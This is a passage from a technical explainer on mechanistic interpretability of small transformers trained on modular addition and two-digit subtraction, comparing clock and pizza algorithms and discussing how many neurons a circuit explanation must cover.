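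The table covers only the |x|/2 half of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the same split used in the argument about the MLP skip. The x/2 half integrates to zero because cos(s + φ) and cos(wc + 2φ) go through different numbers of cycles as φ goes around the circle. For the whole of ReLU, the best limits in the paper's appendix are 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34, while the integral's average size is 0.42. The guarantee for the whole function therefore fails for frequency 12 and barely holds for frequency 21.

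To see how general the account is, Yip and colleagues trained 150 more models with the same design, bringing the total to 151. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its pre-activation and its output weights, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512. Of the 100 matching models, 78 had an R² above 0.9 between the output phase and twice the input phase at all key frequencies. Every measured error was below 0.1 at 295 (82%) of the 358 key frequencies in these 100 models.

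The doubling of phases at every key frequency is therefore confirmed for about half of the 151 models. The share is not higher partly because a single mismatched neuron excludes a model, but some of the excluded models may also work somewhat differently.

### Clocks and pizzas

The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is the difference between two algorithms that Zhong and colleagues named the clock and the pizza. Both place the numbers on circles:

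```
clock:  logit of c = cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza:  logit of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues proposed, adds the two angles by multiplying waves, so the combined point lies on the circle however far apart a and b are. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line identifies the answer. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is the average's distance from the centre, so it is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite, and the algorithm handles these pairs poorly.

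The pizza algorithm suits an MLP because it doesn't require multiplication. Zhong and colleagues showed that absolute values are enough, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which has an error of at most about 0.17. The approximation takes four neurons, because each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It is a coarse version of the integral, with four rectangles at phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Four more neurons, at the phases halfway between, approximate sin 2t in the same way.

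To find out which algorithm a model uses, Zhong and colleagues tested whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the logit depends only on that difference and near 1 if the difference has no effect. A model with constant attention scored 0.17 and one with ordinary attention 0.85. When they reduced the first model's embedding to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

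Zhong and colleagues then trained many models with attention weights between constant and ordinary. At a fixed width, models switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became closer to ordinary, and wider models switched at a point closer to ordinary attention. They explain this by the relative strength of the linear layers and the attention heads. But the type of attention alone doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns. After several tries, they found a model with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that met their definition of a pizza. They also saw a pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a model with ordinary attention and then fade.

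Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fits the complete logits of their main model better than the pizza formula does (R² of 0.98 compared to 0.86), even though the model has constant attention and should use the pizza algorithm. For the part of the logits that comes from the |x|/2 half of ReLU, the pizza formula fits better (0.99 compared to 0.85). So the model does run the pizza algorithm, and something else makes the complete logits look like those of a clock.

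They traced the difference to a smaller wave in each neuron's pre-activation. For most neurons, the second-largest wave has twice the main frequency and a phase of about 2φ + π. By the same formula for adding cosines, it equals:

```
½ [cos(2wa + 2φ + π) + cos(2wb + 2φ + π)] = −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)
```

This wave already has the full angle w(a+b), so its angle does not have to be doubled. The x/2 term of ReLU passes the wave on unchanged, and the output weights turn it into a multiple of −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)). For the correct answer, this is the extra score described earlier, which compensates for the pizza algorithm's weakness on nearly opposite pairs. If the second wave's contribution were half as large as the main wave's, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) would range from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0 to 1.

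These waves come from the extra circles in the embedding that Zhong and colleagues had found and judged unimportant to the final predictions. The extra circles do matter little for accuracy, but they clearly affect the size of the logits, and therefore the loss. They also help explain why the pizza formula fitted so well in the earlier paper, where reducing the embedding to a single circle removed the wave that makes the logits look like a clock.

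### Degree-1 and degree-2 fits

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. Part of their case concerns the formulas that fit individual neurons. A degree-1 formula only adds waves in a to waves in b. A degree-2 formula can also include products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues had fitted degree-2 formulas to their neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that in the first layer, degree-1 formulas fit well in every architecture they tried:

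```
cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)
```

They contrast this with the 2023 result, but the two formulas describe different quantities. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a longer paper from the same group, defines such a "simple neuron" by its pre-activation, the input to ReLU. Nanda and colleagues fitted the activation, the output. As the integral shows, ReLU turns a degree-1 input into an output that contains products, so one neuron can satisfy both descriptions.

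For an ideal simple neuron with equal phases and no threshold, the degree-1 waves explain about 74% of the variance in activation over all pairs of inputs. Adding products such as cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) raises this to 96%, and adding squares such as cos²(wa) raises it to 99%. A degree-2 formula should therefore fit the activations well even if the pre-activations have degree 1, so a good fit can't show whether the heads or the ReLU did the multiplying.

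The two groups disagree about the heads. If attention contributes products, the pre-activations should contain them too. In the model of Nanda and colleagues, two of the heads supply products, at frequencies 35 and 52. Their fitted attention formula implies that products make up between 21% and 30% of the variance in what either head adds to a neuron's pre-activation at its own frequency. The other heads also add plain waves at those frequencies, so products probably make up a smaller share of the total. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where the heads supply no products, the pre-activations must be close to degree 1, and the neurons' task is the same as in a constant-attention model.

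*On the geometry and topology of representations* gives several kinds of evidence that attention contributes little. It re-analyses the models that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of a clock and a pizza. For one cluster in each model, two numbers per input capture over 99% of the variance in the pre-activations. Plotted against each other, these numbers fill a disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. A clock would have put all the points on the circle. The paper shows this for only one cluster of the clock model, at frequency 21, and that cluster could be like those at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 in the model of Nanda and colleagues.

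The paper also compares 703 trained models of each type by recording the input pair that activates each neuron most. If a neuron has the same phase for a and b, that pair has a = b. The recorded pairs usually had a = b with both constant and ordinary attention, and the two distributions were very similar, with a distance of about 0.03 on a standard statistical measure. Both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

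Networks of that last type suggest how a model could produce clock-like logits without multiplying waves before the MLP. Their neurons have different phases for a and b, and the formula for adding cosines then gives:

```
½ [cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)]
  = cos( w(a−b)/2 + (φ_a − φ_b)/2 ) · cos( w(a+b)/2 + (φ_a + φ_b)/2 )
```

The first factor now differs between neurons, so the pairs that silence one neuron don't silence the others. If the phase differences are spread evenly, the dependence on a − b averages out over the cluster. The paper suggests that the measures used to tell clocks from pizzas actually detect whether φ_a and φ_b are equal. It also concedes that attention plays a role, since with ordinary attention some neurons respond to a degree-1 wave plus a degree-2 wave at the same frequency. It attributes this to the heads acting as a weak nonlinearity.

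Whether the two kinds of transformer are nearly the same depends on the measure. Gradient symmetricity, another measure from Zhong and colleagues, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. On this measure, the distance between constant and ordinary attention was 0.77, which the paper itself classes as a very strong difference. The compared models also added modulo 59 and had far weaker weight decay than the model of Nanda and colleagues, which could affect how much the heads contribute.

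The unified algorithm is more abstract than either formula. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In a trained network, each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a few candidates, and only the correct one scores well at every frequency. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and report that both kinds of transformer follow this rule.

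At that level, the clock and the pizza do use the same method, which is also how frequencies 14, 35 and 52 jointly eliminate the answers that are off by 8 and by 16. But such a description doesn't specify which component multiplies the waves. To find out for the model of Nanda and colleagues, one would have to fit the pre-activations of the clusters at frequencies 35 and 52 with and without products.

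## A second case: two-digit subtraction

In modular addition the numbers form a circle, but in ordinary subtraction they lie on a line with two ends, and the answers can be negative. Anders (2023), in *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the difference?*, studied a one-layer transformer that performs this task. An earlier companion post covers how the same model predicts the sign. Like the modular-addition model, it has four heads and 512 ReLU neurons, but its neurons use straight lines as well as waves.

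The input is "a−b=", where a and b run from 0 to 99 and each number is a single token. The model predicts the sign at the "=" position and the number at the next position, which holds the sign. For "46−16=", the correct outputs are "+" and then "30". Zero counts as positive, so "+" is correct for 5,050 of the 10,000 possible problems, or 50.5%.

Anders leaves out the MLP skip and reports checking that the direct path and the heads' direct effects are negligible compared to the MLP's output. The post gives no figure for this and doesn't describe the test, and the claim appears only in the analysis of the sign.

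A figure would be especially useful here, because the skip could predict the sign without any neurons. If one head fetches a and another fetches b, they can add a multiple of a − b to the "+" logit and subtract it from the "−" logit. With a small constant for the case a = b, this gives the right sign on every input. In modular addition with constant attention, by contrast, the skip can't favour the correct answer on average. The skip could also help a little with the number, because small differences are more common (the answer is 1 for 198 problems and 99 for only two).

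### Predicting the sign

At the "=" position, two heads mostly fetch a and the other two mostly fetch b. Their approximate attention weights are:

| Head | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on "−" and "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each head adds an amount to a neuron's pre-activation that depends on the number it fetches. In a little over half of the neurons, these amounts contain a clear straight-line trend, with opposite slopes for a and b. The pre-activation is then roughly a line in the difference:

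```
pre-activation ≈ c1 (a − b) + c2
```

Neuron 17 has c1 = −0.024 and c2 = 0.126. On "46−16=" its pre-activation is about −0.59, so ReLU sets it to zero. On "16−46=" its pre-activation is about 0.85, so the neuron is active. The pre-activation crosses zero at a − b = 5.25, so the neuron is off whenever a exceeds b by more than 5.

Anders also fitted a line to each head's contribution to this neuron. The line explained 97% and 89% of the variance for heads 1 and 2, but only 68% and 53% for heads 0 and 3. In the second post, Anders reports fixing a bug in the code that computed these contributions, but gives no new percentages. The fits to the pre-activations don't depend on that code.

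The neuron-logit map W_L then pushes the two signs in opposite directions. Its rows for "+" and "−" are at an angle of about 149°, so a neuron that raises one logit usually lowers the other. Where a is larger than b, the "+" logit is about 20 and the "−" logit about 0. As b grows beyond a, the first falls and the second rises by about the same amount. Anders summarises the algorithm like this, where B₊ and B₋ are constants:

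```
if a ≥ b:   "+" logit ≈ B₊               "−" logit ≈ B₋
if a < b:   "+" logit ≈ B₊ − m(b − a)    "−" logit ≈ B₋ + m(b − a)
```

The model therefore detects negative results and otherwise answers "+". To measure the constants, Anders set the embeddings of a and b to zero, which leaves only the parts of the input that never change. The "+" logit was then 18.6 and the "−" logit 6.21. The model answered "+" every time, so its accuracy was 50.5%, and the loss rose about a hundredfold. This rise is consistent with the logits. A lead of 12.4 for "+" gives a loss of about 12.4 on each of the 49.5% of problems with a negative answer, which averages to 6.1 over all problems, or 90 times the original 0.068.

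A likely reason that "+" is the default is that the important neurons are active mainly on one side, so a constant has to determine the answer on the other. Anders suggests instead that "+" is the default because it is correct slightly more often, but that would justify a lead of only ln(50.5/49.5), or 0.02.

The summary formula is only approximate. The measured constant for "−" is 6.21, but the logit is close to 0 where a is larger than b. This gap may arise because setting the embeddings to zero also removes anything the heads add on every input. The bend also can't be exactly at a = b. "−" trails by 12.4 there, so it could win at b − a = 1 only if the slope m were above 6.2, and the "−" logit would then exceed 600 at b − a = 99. If the bend were at a − b = 5.25, where neuron 17 switches on, a slope of about 1.1 would be enough.

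The best evidence for the lines comes from a test in which Anders replaced the pre-activations of all 512 neurons with their best-fitting lines and kept the real ReLU and output weights. The loss rose from 0.068 to 0.080, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.93%. The waves in the neurons therefore contribute little to the sign. The activations need no further formula here, because applying ReLU to a line replaces its negative part with zero.

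Large language models also make errors on negative results. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that when b is larger than a, pretrained models often get the magnitude right but leave out the minus sign. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could still distinguish positive from negative results, though this doesn't show that later parts of the model use that information. These errors are only loosely comparable to the toy model's, since a language model can write a positive number without a sign, while Anders's model always outputs either "+" or "−".

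### Predicting the number

The heads have different roles at the next position. Head 3 attends to a and head 0 to b if the sign is "+", and they swap if it is "−". Head 3 therefore fetches the larger number and head 0 the smaller one, so the neurons always subtract the smaller number from the larger. Heads 1 and 2, which each fetched one number to determine the sign, now spread their attention over all the tokens and contribute little. When Anders forced heads 0 and 3 to follow this rule exactly and removed the attention of heads 1 and 2, the loss fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168.

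Under this rule, the model's first prediction is an input to its second, which could be tested directly by inserting the wrong sign. Inserting "−" after "46−16=" should make head 0 fetch 46 and head 3 fetch 16. Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on their larger models of multi-digit subtraction, designing each ablation to change the answer in a way they could predict exactly. A low loss after a replacement is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model still works.

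Anders found straight lines and waves in the contributions of heads 0 and 3 to the neurons. The waves had three key frequencies, 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per unit, so they repeat roughly every 3, 2.6 and 2.1 numbers. Each frequency also required an extra term, a wave whose height changes slowly over the numbers 0 to 99. The full formula explained at least 97% of the variance for most neurons. Reconstructing all the pre-activations with it raised the loss to 0.0341, while leaving out the extra terms raised the loss more than tenfold.

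The extra terms may arise because these numbers lie on a line. A wave in modular addition has to return to its starting point after 113 steps, but a wave over 0 to 99 doesn't have to return to its starting point. A wave that doesn't complete a whole number of cycles appears in a frequency spectrum as a peak with power spread around it, falling with the square of the distance from the peak. Anders saw roughly this pattern in neuron 76 and called the neuron a mess. The neuron may contain little more than a clean wave whose frequency lies between two of the frequencies in the spectrum.

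A simpler formula worked better. For a ≥ b, Anders described each neuron's pre-activation with a line and one wave in each number, both at the same frequency:

```
pre-activation ≈ m(a − b) + c + A1 cos(wa + φ1) + A2 cos(wb + φ2)
```

Here w is 2π times one of the three key frequencies. Anders fitted the formula only on the 2,500 problems with a between 50 and 99 and b between 0 and 49, then used it for every problem, swapping a and b when b was larger. Replacing all the pre-activations with these fits raised the loss from 0.0181 to 0.0222 and lowered accuracy from 99.94% to 99.92%, or two extra errors in 10,000. The fits had to extrapolate to about half of the problems with a ≥ b, so the formula must capture a pattern that holds well beyond the problems used to fit it.

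The line and the waves are useful for different reasons. If the logit of each answer c contained the wave cos(w(a − b − c)) at all three key frequencies, with equal weights, then for a ≥ b the correct answer would score 3, an answer off by 1 would score −2.2, and an answer off by 46 would score 2.2. The fast waves separate neighbouring numbers easily but are worse at ruling out some distant ones.

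The neuron-logit map has peaks at the three key frequencies and a fourth at 0.01, or one cycle per 100 numbers. Anders links the fourth peak to the neurons' straight lines. In the same example, adding a wave at this fourth frequency with equal weight would raise the correct answer's lead over its closest rival from 0.77 to 1.56.

The slow pattern isn't always helpful. Neuron 17 is active here when a and b are both small and close together, and it correctly raises the logits of small answers. But it also raises the logits of large answers, which other neurons would have to cancel. Anders thinks this may be an error in what the model learned.

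Much larger models represent numbers in a similar way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the number representations in three language models as a line plus waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-100 wave matches the slow wave in the subtraction model. The shorter periods differ from the subtraction model's, probably because the language models learned from text written in base 10, while the subtraction model's number tokens have no visible digits.

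Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested their formula by inserting it into the model. For the problem a − 23, they ran a prompt with a different first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the formula's version for a. This raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.05, compared to 7.45 with the real stream and 2.93 with a polynomial with the same number of terms. The line and the waves therefore carry most of the information about a that the model uses for this subtraction. But the test leaves the later neurons unchanged, so it doesn't show how they turn two such representations into an answer.

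### The formula that failed after the ReLU

Anders tried to explain this last step with a formula for what ReLU does to the two waves:

```
ReLU[ A1 cos(wa + φ1) + A2 cos(wb + φ2) ]
  ≈ ½ [ A1 cos(wa + φ1) + A2 cos(wb + φ2) ]
    + A3 cos(wa + φ1) cos(wb + φ2)
```

The product on the last line is the important part, because it combines a and b. Anders subtracted the line from each neuron's fitted activation, fitted this formula to the rest, and added the line back. Using the results in place of the real activations ruined the model's performance:

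| Replacement | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| Formula for the pre-activations, real ReLU | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
| Formula for the activations | 2.496 | 19.79% |
| The same, with A3 multiplied by 2π | 0.091 | 98.79% |

Anders calls the last result perverse and doesn't explain it. The problem must lie in the formula that replaces the ReLU, because the fits to the pre-activations work well with the real ReLU. In that case (second row), they explain 95% of the variance in the activations and give almost the same answers as the original model.

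One likely cause is the line. The formula treats the waves separately from it, but ReLU acts on their sum. If the line is high enough, the neuron is always active and ReLU passes the waves through without creating any product. If it is low enough, the neuron is always off. For two waves of amplitude 1, averaging over all the angles gives the size of the product for each value of the line:

| Value of the line | Size of the product, A3 |
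|---|---|
| −2 or lower | 0 |
| −1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 16/(3π²) ≈ 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 or higher | 0 |

In the subtraction model, the value of the line is m(a − b) + c, so the size of the product changes with the difference that the model has to calculate. Anders's formula gives each neuron a single A3 for all inputs, so a fit that averages over inputs with large products and inputs with none will underestimate the large ones.

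A formula can also fit the activations well but get the product badly wrong, and could therefore lose most of the information about the answer, which is in the product. This can happen when the line is 0 and the waves are equally large, because the separate waves in a and b already explain most of the variance in the activation, as they do for the ideal simple neuron in modular addition.

This may be why multiplying A3 by 2π helped. If Anders chose A3 by least squares, as in the other fits, any other value must fit the activations worse. The boosted formula would then describe the neurons less accurately, even though it gives far better answers. It probably works because it restores the balance between the product and the other terms. Anders reports no other multiplier, so there is no reason to think that 2π itself is special. It is also unclear whether the changing line can account for a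 factor as large as 6.3.

The product also creates waves that the model doesn't need. Suppose a neuron's column of W_L is a wave with phase φ3. Write a' for wa + φ1, b' for wb + φ2 and c' for wc + φ3. The neuron's contribution to the logit of c then contains:

```
cos a' cos b' cos c' = ½ cos(a' − b') cos c'
                         + ½ cos(a' + b') cos c'
```

The first term is the sum of two waves, one in a' − b' − c' and one in a' − b' + c'. Only the wave in a' − b' − c' can peak at the correct answer, c = a − b, for every pair with a ≥ b. In Anders's plots, the logits vary only with a − b, which suggests that the second term, which contains a' + b', cancels across neurons. Anders proposed that the phases are responsible but ran out of time to test this.

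The analysis of modular addition by Yip and colleagues, published a year later, suggests what to look for. The doubled phase in their models is the sum of two equal input phases, one for each number. The equivalent for subtraction is φ3 = φ1 − φ2. If φ1 and φ2 are also spread evenly and independently around the circle, one can average over a large group of neurons without replacing the ReLU. For neurons with the same line and equal weights, with L for the line's value on the given input, the average contribution is:

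```
average of ReLU[ L + A1 cos(wa + φ1) + A2 cos(wb + φ2) ] · cos(wc + φ1 − φ2)
  = ¼ A3(L) · cos(w(a − b − c))
```

All the other waves average to zero, including the separate waves in a and b. The result depends only on a − b and c, as in Anders's plots, and its size changes with the line. This account would explain the MLP's output without a formula for each neuron's activation. Plotting φ3 against φ1 − φ2 for each neuron would show whether the trained model has this pattern. Anders was about 85% confident of having found the model's algorithm, and considered the steps after the ReLU the least secure part.

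## How many neurons must be analysed

The modular-addition and subtraction models each have 512 neurons. An explanation may not have to cover all of them, but how many it must cover depends on which of these questions it is meant to answer:

- **Description:** for how many neurons does a formula reproduce the activation?
- **Necessity:** which neurons does the model fail without?
- **Sufficiency:** how few neurons can do the task when the rest are ablated?

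The number of neurons that must be analysed can vary greatly with the criterion used to choose them. A formula may fit a neuron that hardly affects the logits, and some important neurons may have no known formula. If two groups of neurons can each do the whole task alone, each group is sufficient but neither is necessary.

### Neurons that a formula describes

The best-known count for modular addition is the number of neurons whose activations a simple formula describes well. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a degree-2 formula at a single key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the formula explained more than 85% of the variance. When they replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the formulas at once, the loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and the accuracy didn't change. If all margins fell equally, each fell by about 0.03 nats.

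The formulas can therefore replace the real activations of these 433 neurons, and the variance they miss hardly affects the answers. But the other 79 neurons kept their real activations during the test, so the test doesn't show whether the model needs them. They might contribute nothing, or they might do something important that no single-frequency formula captures. Finding out would require mean-ablating the 79 while keeping the 433. The split also depends on the chosen cut-off of 85%, since a neuron at 84% counts as undescribed even though the formula captures most of what it does.

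In a stricter test, Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of each formula that depend on a + b, the waves cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies. The loss fell by 77%, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. It may seem surprising that a model works better with less information, but some improvement is to be expected for almost any model. Keeping only the part of an activation that depends on a + b is the same as averaging it over all 113 pairs with the same sum. If the MLP skip is negligible, this also averages the logits, z. All 113 pairs have the same correct answer, and the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, so for every sum s:

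```
loss( average of z over pairs with sum s )
    ≤ average of loss(z) over pairs with sum s
```

This holds even for a model that has memorised every answer, so the lower loss alone is not evidence that the model adds angles. The restriction to the key frequencies is more informative, because a model that gave the correct answer a high logit and every other answer the same low logit would use all 56 frequencies equally.

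The stricter test simplifies each neuron without reducing the number of neurons. Hundreds still contribute to the ten weighted sums that determine the logits.

### The ranking curve

To measure sufficiency and necessity, an analyst can rank the neurons and see how performance changes as more of them are kept:

1. Give each neuron a score, such as its average centred contribution to the correct answer's logit.
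2. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores, set all others to their average activations, and measure the loss, L_k.
3. Repeat this for different values of k and plot the share of the loss that the kept neurons recover.
4. Do the same for random sets of k neurons, and for the complement, meaning all neurons except the top k.

The score and the recovered loss are:

```
score_i      = average over inputs of
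               (N_i − mean N_i) × centred W_L[correct answer, i]

recovered(k) = (L_none − L_k) / (L_none − L_full)
```

L_none is the loss with every neuron ablated, and L_full is the loss of the intact model. The score subtracts the neuron's mean activation because mean ablation leaves the mean in place. For modular addition, the subtraction makes no difference because each answer is correct for the same number of pairs and a centred column of W_L sums to zero. A constant activation therefore adds nothing to the average.

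The following example uses invented numbers. A model has six neurons and two possible answers, each correct on half of the inputs. On every input, the neurons' deviations from their average activations add 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1 to the correct answer's margin. With all neurons ablated, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With all six intact, the margin is 9 and the loss is 0.00012. The table shows the recovered loss:

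| k | Keep the top k | Remove the top k | Keep k at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 99.0% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 81.7% | 70.3% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 100.0% | −89.5% | 97.8% |

Keeping one neuron is enough to recover 97% of the loss, but removing it loses only 1%, because the other neurons can compensate. An analyst has to remove three neurons to destroy the model's performance. Removing a fourth makes the model worse than guessing, because the only remaining neuron with any effect favours the wrong answer. Keeping the top four neurons recovers all of the loss, but four random neurons recover 98% on average, so that result is weak evidence for the ranking.

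In a one-layer model without layer normalisation, the neurons' contributions to the logits add up, so no other set of k neurons can give the correct answer a higher average centred logit than the top k. But the top k may not have the lowest loss, because the loss depends mostly on the wrong answers with the highest logits. Suppose the top k neurons in the modular-addition model all belonged to the frequency-14 cluster. They would raise the correct answer's logit on average, but they would raise the logit of an answer that is off by 8 almost as much. Replacing a few of them with lower-scoring neurons from another cluster would reduce the loss.

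To avoid this problem, one can add neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the loss most. With 512 neurons this takes about 131,000 measurements, which is manageable for a model this small because each measurement only requires changing the final sum.

For a very accurate model, the recovered loss also obscures large differences in loss. Mean-ablating all the neurons in the modular-addition model should raise its loss to about 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing. A set of neurons with a loss of 0.047 would then recover 99%, even though its loss is about 200,000 times that of the intact model. Plotting L_k itself on a logarithmic scale makes such differences visible.

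### Keeping and removing neurons in the subtraction model

The analysis of how the subtraction model predicts the sign tested both sufficiency and necessity. It fitted a line in a − b to each neuron's pre-activation and counted the neuron as important if the slope was above 0.001 in absolute value. A slope of 0.001 changes the pre-activation by about 0.2 as a − b goes from −99 to 99. Of the 512 neurons, 270 (53%) met this threshold.

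| Neurons kept | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.068 | 98.55% |
| Only the 270 that passed | 0.069 | 98.53% |
| Only the other 242 | 3.79 | 12.7% |

The 270 neurons are clearly sufficient for predicting the sign. The removal test is harder to interpret because its 12.7% accuracy is far below the 50.5% the model would get by always answering "+".

The likely reason is that the test zeroed the neurons, which also removed their average outputs. These averages are part of the constant that makes "+" the default and keeps the logits of both signs above those of the 100 number tokens. Without them, the model may output a number where the sign should be, or choose the wrong sign on most problems. The neurons are probably necessary, but the drop from 98.5% to 12.7% exaggerates how much the model depends on the information they carry about a and b. Mean ablation would give a fairer estimate.

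Fewer than 270 neurons may be sufficient. The threshold applies to a neuron's input, not its effect on the logits, so a neuron with a steep slope passes even if its weights for "+" and "−" are close to zero. Ranking the 270 neurons by logit contribution could show whether a much smaller group is sufficient.

### Why there is no fixed fraction

84.6% and 53% measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that modular addition needs more neurons than subtraction. Even with a single definition, the fraction would depend on several other choices.

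The number of neurons that must be analysed depends on which output is being explained. In the subtraction model, the count of 270 applies only to the sign. Other neurons respond mainly to waves, which help to predict the number at the next position, and many respond to both lines and waves. Removing the 242 neurons not needed for the sign could ruin the model's predictions of the number.

The required accuracy matters too, as a hand-built network for addition modulo 113 illustrates. The network has no attention heads and needs no training. Each neuron gets a random frequency and two random phases, s1 and s2:

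```
activation               = ReLU( ½ [cos(wa + s1) + cos(wb + s2)] )
output weight, answer c  = cos(wc + s1 + s2)
```

With 256 random neurons, the network gets over 95% of the answers right, and with 512 it gets all of them right. Each neuron slightly raises the correct answer's score and adds random errors. The total increase in the score grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. Doubling the number of neurons therefore improves the ratio of this increase to the errors by a factor of about 1.4.

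The same network has redundant neurons. If an analyst randomly splits its 512 neurons into two halves, each half is a random network of 256 neurons and should get over 95% right. Either half is then sufficient by that standard, so neither is necessary.

Trained networks of the same type can use neurons more efficiently: one reached nearly perfect accuracy with only 100. Its neurons learned almost the same pattern, with an output phase close to the sum of the two input phases. Replacing the weights of more than 90% of these neurons with fitted waves left accuracy above 80%. Accuracy fell much more than in the modular-addition transformer, perhaps partly because 100 neurons have less redundancy to absorb errors in the fits.

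Training doesn't always use the smallest number of neurons, however. Suppose a neuron has input weights u and output weights v. Because ReLU(x/√2) = ReLU(x)/√2, two neurons with weights u/√2 and v/√2 have exactly the same combined effect:

```
v ReLU(u·x) = 2 × (v/√2) ReLU( (u/√2)·x )

sum of squared weights:   |u|² + |v|² = 2 × ( |u|²/2 + |v|²/2 )
```

The sum of squared weights is also the same, so a penalty on that sum doesn't favour either version. But the explanation now has twice as many neurons, each contributing half as much to the logits. The cluster that Yip and colleagues studied most closely has about 116 neurons, although seven evenly spaced ones could do nearly the same job. The neuron count can therefore reflect how training happened to distribute the computation across neurons more than how complicated the algorithm is.

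### Circuits for a whole task in larger models

Recent studies of larger models report much smaller fractions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The main task is subject-verb agreement, such as predicting "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent".

In a deep network, later layers transform a neuron's output, so no fixed column of W_L gives its effect on the logits. Arora and colleagues instead estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, multiplying the change in its activation between two matching sentences by the sensitivity of the margin to that activation. In a one-layer model without layer normalisation, this gives exactly the neuron's contribution to the change in margin. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, mean-ablated the rest, and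 tested the result on 40 other pairs. Their two measures have the same form as the recovered loss but use the margin, m:

```
faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)
completeness = (m without the circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)
```

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. The abstract describes a circuit of about 100 neurons, and the detailed results show nearly perfect scores on both measures with about 200. This is around 0.04% of the model's neurons, although the method counts the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons.

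Circuit size also depends on which units the researchers rank and how they estimate each unit's effect. When they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons, the circuits were about 100 times larger. They suggest this is because the neurons form a privileged basis and the output's coordinates do not. An older method of estimating effects also required more neurons to reach the same scores.

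An even smaller circuit handles much of the same task in Pythia-1b, a model with 131,072 neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". They started with 21 candidate neurons, some picked by hand, and removed three that made little difference. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons detect plural subjects, the head moves this information to the position before the verb, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Some of those eight work against the correct form.

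Yao and colleagues evaluated the circuit using the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, a gap that averages 3.48. Setting the circuit to its average activations cuts the gap to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% necessary. To test sufficiency, they gave the circuit the activations from the matching sentence with the other subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet". This changed the gap from 3.48 to −2.29. A complete switch would have changed it to −3.48, so the circuit is 83% sufficient.

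The swap tests a different kind of sufficiency from the ranking curve. The other neurons keep working normally during the swap, so the result shows that 18 neurons and a head can largely control which verb form the model prefers, but not that the model could choose a verb with only those neurons. Yao and colleagues also limited the search to one route through the model. They left out the first layer's MLP because ablating it at the subject disrupts the whole model, and they note that another head carries some of the same information.

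On the same measures, the head and all the neurons on that route are together 83% necessary and 88% sufficient, so the 18 neurons have nearly the same effect as about 115,000. The circuit also works on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where it is 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, although it fails when an adverb comes between the noun phrase and the verb.

The number of important neurons can change during training even if the model's behaviour hardly does. Yao and colleagues estimated how many top-ranked neurons at the subject make up a set that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. In Pythia-1b, which had already learned agreement by step 2,000, the estimate was 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

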